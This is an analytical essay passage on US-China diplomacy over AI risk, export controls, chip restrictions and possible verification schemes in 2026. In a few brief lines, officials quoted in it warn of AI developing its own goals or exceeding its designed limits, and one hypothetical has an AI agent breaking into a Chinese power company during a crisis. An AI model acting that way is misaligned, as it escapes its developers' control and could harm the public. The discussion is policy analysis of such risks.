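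Senior officials also take AI risk seriously, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay in September on six principal risks. One was a threat to China's political regime, which Washington has little interest in helping to prevent. On November 16 an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that AI could improve so fast that it developed its own goals and threatened human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for slowing AI development.

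### How Chinese critics answered American calls to slow down

The US government has not offered to pause or cap advanced AI, so Beijing has never had to respond to such an offer. The closest proposal came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, who called on September 12 for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American firms.

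Amodei had made the proposal easy to reject by urging Washington, in the same essay, to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted to slow China down with restrictions while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao, who had argued for cooperation in May, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports both responses.

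Amodei could reply that his plan needs both parts. If American laboratories slow down while Chinese ones continue, the Americans lose their lead and the world gets no safer. Restricting China's access to chips would give the American laboratories time to slow down. This argument is coherent for an American audience, but it offers China nothing. To a Chinese official, it means that both countries should slow down with the United States ahead.

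The official response was hostile but brief. On September 14 the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. Stan also reports that MOFCOM called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". This may be mistaken, because MOFCOM had used almost the same words on September 9, three days before the essay appeared, in a statement about American claims that Chinese companies were copying US models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried that statement.

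Commentators in the *Global Times* were harsher. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought talk of runaway AI gave American companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming lead.

American officials opposed slowing down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead. Qi's article presents the proposal to slow down and the refusal to do so as two forms of the same effort to contain China. Anyone who reasons this way will learn nothing about US intentions from Washington's choice, because they expect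 a government trying to contain China to do either.

Some evidence against Ma's prediction soon appeared. On November 30 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost". These delays were small and voluntary, and Anthropic acted partly to protect its models from theft, which would also help it commercially. Still, both companies said they had slowed down, and they had not waited for Chinese companies to do the same.

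China's leading AI advisers were not persuaded. At a forum in Hong Kong two days later, Gao Wen, a member of the national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, with safety requirements as strict as those in aviation. Faisal (2026) relays their remarks from the *South China Morning Post* in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

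Gao did leave some room for an agreement. He would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. These risks are close to the ones that CICIR and *Qiushi* described, and Beijing might accept a red line against such systems more readily than a general pause. Recognising such a system in time would be difficult. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would go beyond the limits they had set.

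### The dispute over chips for safety

Many Americans object to giving China chips in exchange for its cooperation. Singer wanted Washington to refuse any such trade, and he also thought a grand bargain to end the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable. He wanted talks limited to extreme risks, beginning with how to test models. He thought China now had its own reasons to take part. A Shanghai laboratory had developed tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the laboratory's results resembled his company's.

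Singer's argument is strong for the kind of cooperation he has in mind, because a reward might teach China to withhold cooperation until it got another. He would also limit what the two sides share. They could compare ways to organise testing teams, but would not reveal how they extract sensitive data from a model.

Other opponents want additional controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees the talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He told Politico that Washington should widen its lead "as much as possible", write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic argued that a close race would make companies in both countries release products before testing them properly, and make both governments reluctant to regulate. Domino Theory, a news site, describes both positions and the replies to them.

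McGuire's plan is almost exactly what Cai said China would refuse. It might still work if the American lead left Beijing no choice, but that seems unlikely. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Benchmarks leave out unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger. But Chinese officials reading these figures would have little reason to accept another country's rules.

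Paul Triolo, the consultant who had criticised the "small yard", replied that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive tighter controls. He thought that publicly portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical discussions harder. The talks survived the first such test when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after the remote-access rule came out. But by December 5 neither government had reported a separate meeting of experts, the kind of discussion Triolo thought would become harder.

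Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, went furthest. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and wanted Washington to consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. He also said that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so Americans should not treat them as non-negotiable. This partly undermines his proposal, because Beijing should be willing to give up less to remove controls that do it less harm. Its reluctance to import the H200 suggests that offering some chips would win very few concessions.

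The disagreement narrows once it is clear what a deal would cover. As Singer says, comparing safety tests or reporting accidents does not require a concession in return. But chips largely determine how large a model a country can train, so American negotiators could hardly ask China to accept a limit on model size while treating its chip supply as a separate subject.

### Real tests or bargaining demands

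A condition is a useful test if Beijing would learn something about American motives from seeing Washington meet it, whereas one that would benefit China whatever Washington intended is a bargaining demand. Chinese officials may not separate the two, since a government that distrusts its rival has good reason to ask for something valuable in advance.

Some of the evidence suggests that Beijing is bargaining. A Yuyuan Tantian post called for proof about American companies' rules before any substantive talks. About three weeks later, Chinese officials attended the first AI dialogue and called it constructive, although Washington had announced no such proof. Either the post never represented government policy or the condition was negotiable. China also proposed new controls on its own AI technologies in October, only weeks before accusing Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus.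 After its rare earth threat succeeded, Beijing may also think it can get more through pressure than by waiting for the United States to prove its sincerity.

Cai's conditions look more like real tests. Reciprocity would oblige China to share its own safety incidents and testing methods, jointly written rules would bind Chinese companies too, and neither condition would get China any chips. Chinese officials also objected to the controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, when Washington was more eager than Beijing to discuss safety, so they did not invent the complaint for the current trade negotiations.

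The clearest evidence of whether Beijing's conditions are tests of US restraint or just demands would be how it behaved after Washington met one. Suppose Trump announced a long freeze on new controls. If China shelved its own AI export controls in response, the freeze would have worked as a test. If MOFCOM asked for another concession instead, the condition would look more like a demand. Washington has never met one of the conditions for long enough to show how Beijing would respond.

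### Three hypothetical offers

The conditions apply differently to each of three hypothetical offers. In the first, Washington only puts the incident channel into operation. In the second, it promises not to add export controls or Entity List companies for 12 months but keeps the existing ones. In the third, it limits the computing power that American developers may use to train a single model and lets outsiders check compliance.

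| Condition | Incident channel alone | 12-month freeze on new controls | Verified cap on the largest US training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for American companies | No | No | Partly: one strict rule, open to inspection |
| No new controls between meetings | No | Yes, for a year | Not unless Washington adds a freeze |
| Movement on chips | No | No | No |
| Rules defined jointly | Yes, if both sides define an "incident" | Only if both sides define a "new control" | Only if China helps design the inspections |
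| Safety not used against civilian AI and open models | No | Yes for new controls; old ones stay | No change |
| Limits on the US government | Only if it reports its own incidents | Yes, on its use of export controls | Only if the cap covers military and intelligence models |
| Durability | Good, because it costs little to keep | Weak, since Congress can still act | Weak, though a delay in training is hard to undo |

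The incident channel would do the least to change Chinese minds about American motives. Even a US government set on containing China would fear an accidental war, so *r* and *c* from the earlier numerical example are nearly equal here. But the channel does not depend on trust, so Xiao could recommend it without first settling the dispute over chips. At a Washington event in October, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with "selective sharing", including discussing incidents that were already public.

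The freeze would answer the most official complaint, and it would be a better test because keeping to it could hurt the United States. If Nvidia designed another chip just below the American limits, as it did with the A800, US officials would have to let China buy it for the rest of the year. A government set on containment would find that harder to accept than a restrained one would. Beijing would learn most if a scandal like the Megaspeed affair broke out during the freeze and Washington still added no restrictions.

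Much would depend on whether the offer's wording covers existing rules as well as new ones. The affiliates rule will return on January 10, 2027 unless officials act, and Washington could argue that its return is not a new control. If American officials refuse the data-centre licences that fall due in February, they could likewise say they are only applying an existing rule. China would probably see both as broken promises. Congress could also pass the MATCH Act during the freeze. Trump could veto it, but Chinese officials would want to know beforehand whether he would.

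The 2022 chip limits stay fixed while technology improves elsewhere, so even if Washington offered to add no new controls for a year, Chinese companies could end that year further behind the best American chips than they began it. Beijing might still accept the offer, but it would probably see it as a pause in the dispute, not as proof that Washington had given up trying to preserve its lead.

A verified cap would be the strongest evidence of restraint, because it would directly limit the lead that Sullivan and Bessent said the United States must keep. The size of a training run is roughly

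number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training.

If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, about 320,000 H200s would reach it in 90 days, assuming each maintained 40% of its top speed, or about 400 trillion operations a second. A company with 10,000 H200s, about as many as ByteDance had received on the mainland by the summer, would need nearly eight years with those chips alone. The cap would therefore stop the largest American developers long before it affected a Chinese company with that many chips.

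By that arithmetic, a cap on American companies alone would shrink the American lead, because Chinese companies could keep approaching the level at which the Americans had to stop. The Chinese fear that safety limits lock in that lead would be justified if China also had to stop, at the lower level it had already reached. It would also be justified if Washington kept tightening its chip controls so that Chinese companies never reached the cap, which is why Amodei's combination of slower development and stricter controls sounded so bad in Beijing.

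The cap would also be by far the hardest offer to verify. A developer could divide a run among several data centres, or use fewer chips for longer, so inspectors would need records of how companies use their chips over many months. Those records could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic has already refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Semafor. Senators who share Blumenthal's fear of theft would object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Chips with built-in usage tracking might make visits unnecessary, but Chinese regulators objected to similar functions in the H20 and might not accept them if Washington asked China to match the cap.

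James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Inspectors from a neutral country might solve part of the problem, but they would first have to persuade Beijing that the United States was not secretly training AI in a military or intelligence laboratory that the inspectors could not enter.

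## What assurances China has offered in return

When Xi met Biden at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, he offered an assurance much like those he had been hearing from Americans. He said China had no plan to "surpass or unseat the United States", and that the United States should not scheme to suppress and contain China, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China has no plan to surpass or unseat U.S.* (2023). China has also offered principles for governing AI, a new international organisation, safety rules at home and openly released models. Few of these offers require China to give anything up, and none limits how powerful an AI system it may build.

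### Xi's promises at Woodside

At a dinner that evening, Xi told American business and friendship groups that China "never bets against the United States" and had no intention of challenging it, Xinhua's *Xi says peaceful coexistence is even more of a baseline* (2023) reported. He had also told Biden that China would not export its ideology or assume that a strong country must seek hegemony, according to a Russian news agency report in Malaysia's Selangor Journal.

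In March Xi had accused the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". *Decoding Xi's "Tone-Changing" U.S.-China Speech in San Francisco*, published by Asia Society, one of the dinner's hosts, contrasted that accusation with his San Francisco speech. American policy had not softened since March, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls only four weeks before the summit. Xi therefore probably wanted calmer relations for China's own reasons, as Hass had suggested that year.

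It is hard to say what would break Xi's promise not to surpass the United States. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which sounds very much like a plan to surpass the United States in AI. A Chinese official could answer that Xi was only promising not to replace the United States as the leading world power, and that a country can want the best laboratories without wanting that role, but then the promise has little to do with AI.

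Xi's words are no better as evidence of intentions than Biden's denial that the US seeks to contain China. Americans can also contrast them with his speech to party officials that year about a rising East and a declining West.

### Declarations on AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Several other Chinese proposals followed.

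| Offer | Main content | What China has to do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Human control of AI, testing according to risk, an equal right for all countries to develop AI, no technological monopolies or unilateral barriers | Nothing specific | Whether Chinese rules follow the principles |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 13 points, including safety testing, open-source AI and help for developing countries | Cooperate, without fixed targets | Projects that China announces |
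| World AI cooperation organisation, proposed in July 2025 and launched in July 2026 | Training, shared technology and jointly written rules | Work with other members | Membership and projects |
| Partnerships with 28 countries, July 2026 | AI cooperation, mainly with developing countries | Whatever each agreement requires | What the partners receive |
| Xi's statements to Trump, September and November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Nothing specific | Very little |

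The 2023 initiative would require much more of Washington than of Beijing. The United States would have to give up most of its chip controls, while China would have to be "prudent" about military AI. An American sceptic can reasonably conclude that China included the safety principles partly to make its complaint about export controls more attractive. The principles could still be sincere, since a government that feared runaway AI and resented the controls would probably have written about both.

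The partnerships announced in Shanghai in July 2026 commit China to helping other countries build AI, but they do not commit it to any restraint. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the partnerships had helped frighten Washington into holding AI talks. Americans are unlikely to find the partnerships reassuring when Chinese commentators describe them as a success in the competition with the United States.

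Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for writing AI rules. Asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue them but supported the UN as the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Developing countries would have more influence at the UN. But the UN is slow to reach agreement, and China would face less pressure there to accept specific limits than in talks with the United States, the only country whose AI rivals its own.

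Trump's opposition to global AI rules made it easier for China to look responsible. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. As long as Washington rejects global rules, Beijing can support them without having to show which ones it would follow.

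"Human control" also has several meanings. Xi might mean that an officer should approve an attack, that engineers should be able to shut down a runaway model, or that the state should keep dangerous software away from criminals. The last meaning would still allow a government to build autonomous weapons, and China's commerce ministry used the phrase that way in October 2026 to justify new export controls.

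### What China signed, declined and suspended

China has signed broad statements on AI safety. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, it joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious harm. In February 2025 it signed a statement in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Neither text sets specific limits on what countries can do.

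China has been more selective about military AI. In February 2023 it endorsed a general call for responsible military use at a conference in The Hague, but it did not join the more detailed declaration that Washington launched there. In September 2024 about 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul, but China declined. Its foreign ministry gave no specific objection, saying that the Chinese delegation had explained China's own principles and that China would remain constructive. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States signed another declaration that governments considered in Spain in February 2026, so China's decision not to sign that one is weaker evidence of how it differs from Washington.

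In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons narrowly, as ones that cannot be switched off, need no human involvement at any stage, kill indiscriminately and can expand their own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, and an armed drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would apparently remain legal. The Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described would go further than the 2018 position if it covers all military decisions.

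Beijing has also broken off talks that were meant to reduce danger:

- **August 2022.** After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change and other subjects.
- **February 2023.** After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.
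- **July 2024.** China suspended talks on arms control because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. It said that Washington was responsible and would have to respect China's core interests for talks to continue.

China's reasons are consistent, since it regards Taiwan as more important than any of these talks. But the balloon incident is a bad precedent for the channel on AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would be most inclined not to answer just when the channel was most useful. China would give up some leverage by promising to keep the channel open during political disputes, so Washington would learn more from that promise than from another statement of principle.

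### Domestic rules, company promises and open models

China regulates AI more extensively at home than its diplomacy suggests. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register. In April 2026, ten agencies issued measures on AI ethics (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists three developments that July, covering ethics, AI agents and AI that imitates people. Makers of AI companions must keep minors away from virtual romance and remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a human.

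These rules restrict businesses and can drive away their customers, so they show more convincingly than a speech that Chinese officials will regulate AI. But they give little reason to think China would hold back the most powerful systems. The 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that a laboratory trained for internal use. The ethics system relies mainly on institutions reviewing themselves. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that a new legal provision requires the state to strengthen risk prevention but gives companies no detailed duties, and that the government has not published a draft of a general AI law.

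Some Chinese companies have made voluntary promises that come closer to what Washington would want. In May 2024 Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a Chinese industry body's commitments, which cover safety teams and testing. As with American companies' voluntary commitments, outsiders can see who signed but have little way of knowing whether a company ever stopped a project because of its promise.

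Open models are easier to check because anyone can download one and test whether it helps with cyberattacks or refuses dangerous requests. Yuyuan Tantian, the state-linked account that set terms for the AI talks in August, makes this argument in a commentary republished as Shangyou News's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026) (on what it calls the "Chinese AI ban"). It says that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so a country does not need to lead in AI to judge whether a model is safe. This is a good answer to Americans who think only the leader can write the rules.

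Still, publishing a model shows only what that model can do, and its developer may have a stronger one. Publishing also makes misuse harder to prevent, because nobody can recall the copies. China's developers have good commercial reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, but Beijing has not promised that they will keep publishing. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

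### The draft controls on 23 AI technologies

On October 16, 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to an export control list. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries invited comments until November 15. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, and must continue until the final list takes effect.

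The Chinese Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones. China has kept this catalogue since 2001. It covers know-how, such as designs and manufacturing methods, and belongs to a different legal system from the rare earth controls that Beijing suspended after Busan.

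The table lists the main AI provisions. The thresholds come from *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. The exemptions come from the commerce ministry's explanation, which Xinhua published in Chinese. "Parameters" are a model's internal numbers.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that writes and alters malicious software; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performing agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
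| Licence required | Models trained on "important data"; models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top 10; AI that helps to find software flaws; some chip designs and technology for very large computing clusters |
| Licence almost automatic | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; making chips abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
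| Outside the controls | Access through websites, apps or other companies' software; small versions that run on a user's device; technology already public |

For example, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is a closed model. Under the draft, Baidu could let a Malaysian bank send the model questions over the internet without a licence, but would need one to install it on the bank's own servers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top 10, but its developer has already published it, so the controls would hardly affect it.

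The commerce ministry said the AI controls were meant mainly to stop criminals or other hostile groups from obtaining technology that could attack critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. The draft has many exemptions because the ministry also wanted to encourage open-source AI and international cooperation. The ministry said that the revision was routine and did not target any country, and that "the vast majority" of AI technologies "will remain freely exportable" (China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026).

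The ban on exporting AI for malware is the best evidence of responsibility. It would prevent Chinese companies from selling something that could also hurt Americans, and it addresses the danger from non-state actors that Bessent wanted to discuss. But it stops only exports, so China's own military and intelligence services could still develop the same technology, and foreign governments would have trouble finding out.

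Much of the rest looks more like an effort to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. A developer that publishes a restricted model for the whole world gets a licence almost automatically, while one that installs the model for a single foreign customer may have to wait for officials to decide. If officials were mainly worried about misuse, publication should concern them more. The distinction makes sense if Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese AI but not to buy the companies, designs or closed models behind it.

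Rong traces this concern to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Officials could use a published list to stop the next such company from taking its technology abroad before anyone offered to buy the company. Cui Fan, the international trade professor, likewise said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that regularly updating the list can help prevent some cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked".

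### Leverage or hypocrisy

Some Chinese commentators also described the controls as leverage. Rong called the list a bargaining chip for negotiations on AI governance. Yuyuan Tantian said it would allow "targeted interception" of dangerous transfers and give China more power to shape international rules. Neither speaks for the commerce ministry, but Yuyuan Tantian is close enough to the state that American officials would notice its comments.

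The AI provisions, however, give China much less leverage than the rare earth controls. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, argues that China's strength in export controls comes from critical resources and its ability to process them, not from frontier technology. American laboratories can do without the design of a Chinese model, while American carmakers cannot easily replace Chinese magnets. Retaliation for Washington's rule on data centres abroad is also an unlikely motive, because work on the draft was under way months earlier. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing it in the first half of the year, and Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a July report that they were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

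China's thinking on export controls does come partly from its conflict with the United States. In March researchers at four state-affiliated institutes proposed new tests for adding technologies to the export control list. They cited "comprehensive containment" by the West and modelled the tests on the American system, according to Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (2026). Under their proposal, China would restrict a technology only if it led the world in that technology, could enforce the restriction and would lose no more from it than its rivals. China's lead in an advanced type of solar cell could meet the first test. Its largest AI models would probably fail it, which suggests that officials had other reasons for listing them or did not follow the researchers' advice.

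Yuyuan Tantian denies that the Chinese draft amounts to the conduct Beijing condemns. It argues that American controls, such as Biden's withdrawn AI diffusion rule, treat countries differently, while China uses objective technical limits. But the diffusion rule also set a technical limit, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for closed models, and left open models alone. The Chinese draft names no country as a target, but the commerce ministry promised easier exports among members of the world AI cooperation organisation. This is a milder form of the country grouping that Yuyuan Tantian accuses Washington of.

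The differences still favour China. Its draft lets foreigners keep using Chinese models remotely, while Washington's November rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. The draft is also largely consistent with Cai Cuihong's warning against using AI security to restrict open-source models and cloud services. But the ministry defends the list by noting that other major economies control such technologies too. Once Beijing accepts that a government may restrict civilian AI for security reasons, it can no longer treat every American restriction as containment. It has to show that a particular control is too broad or aimed at China's growth, and it can often do so.

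Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Washington announced a major control a month later, but pressure for it had been building for much longer.

### Who should move first

American critics argue that China's offers require it to give up little and often serve to weaken US controls. McGuire, the former Biden official, saw the AI talks as a Chinese attempt to win concessions. Some evidence supports his view. China has offered no limits that other countries could verify on its computing power, the training of its most advanced models or its military AI. Its most specific demands have been about what Washington should stop doing.

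In nuclear arms control, Chinese officials usually argue that the stronger side must move first. When Trump's first administration wanted China to join nuclear talks with Russia, Beijing refused because its arsenal was far smaller. Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said in 2020 that China would be happy to join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. By the same argument, a country with fewer advanced chips would make its disadvantage permanent if it accepted limits on AI now. Chen Xia, the columnist who expected "toothless" clauses from the talks, similarly wrote that Washington wanted global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage.

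The weaker side also has more to fear from openness. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, said in July that talks let Americans see where China was going with AI, and that without them Washington could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was urging Americans to talk to China, but her argument also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to reveal as little as possible.

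This argument is strongest against a cap that would stop China below the American level. It is much weaker as an excuse for refusing to report accidents, keep a crisis channel open or let outsiders confirm that a company follows its own safety promises, since none of these would leave China further behind. Chinese commentators also undermine the argument when they boast of China's progress, since a smaller gap would give Beijing less reason to wait. A *Global Times* commentary in July, quoted by Asia Times, said that Chinese models were going "toe-to-toe" with those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

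Washington has a similar excuse for waiting, because any American limit would help China catch up, and China has not said what it would limit once it caught up. Simultaneous steps would avoid some of this difficulty, and the October draft already contains a measure that both countries could use. Under the assumptions used earlier for a training cap, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H200s for 90 days, or 10,000 for a little under ten months. The two governments could agree to tell each other when one of their companies begins a run of that size, without stopping it or revealing how the model works. More American companies would probably have to report at first, so the stronger side would disclose more. China would still have to report runs it now keeps private, and Washington would still need a way to find unreported ones.
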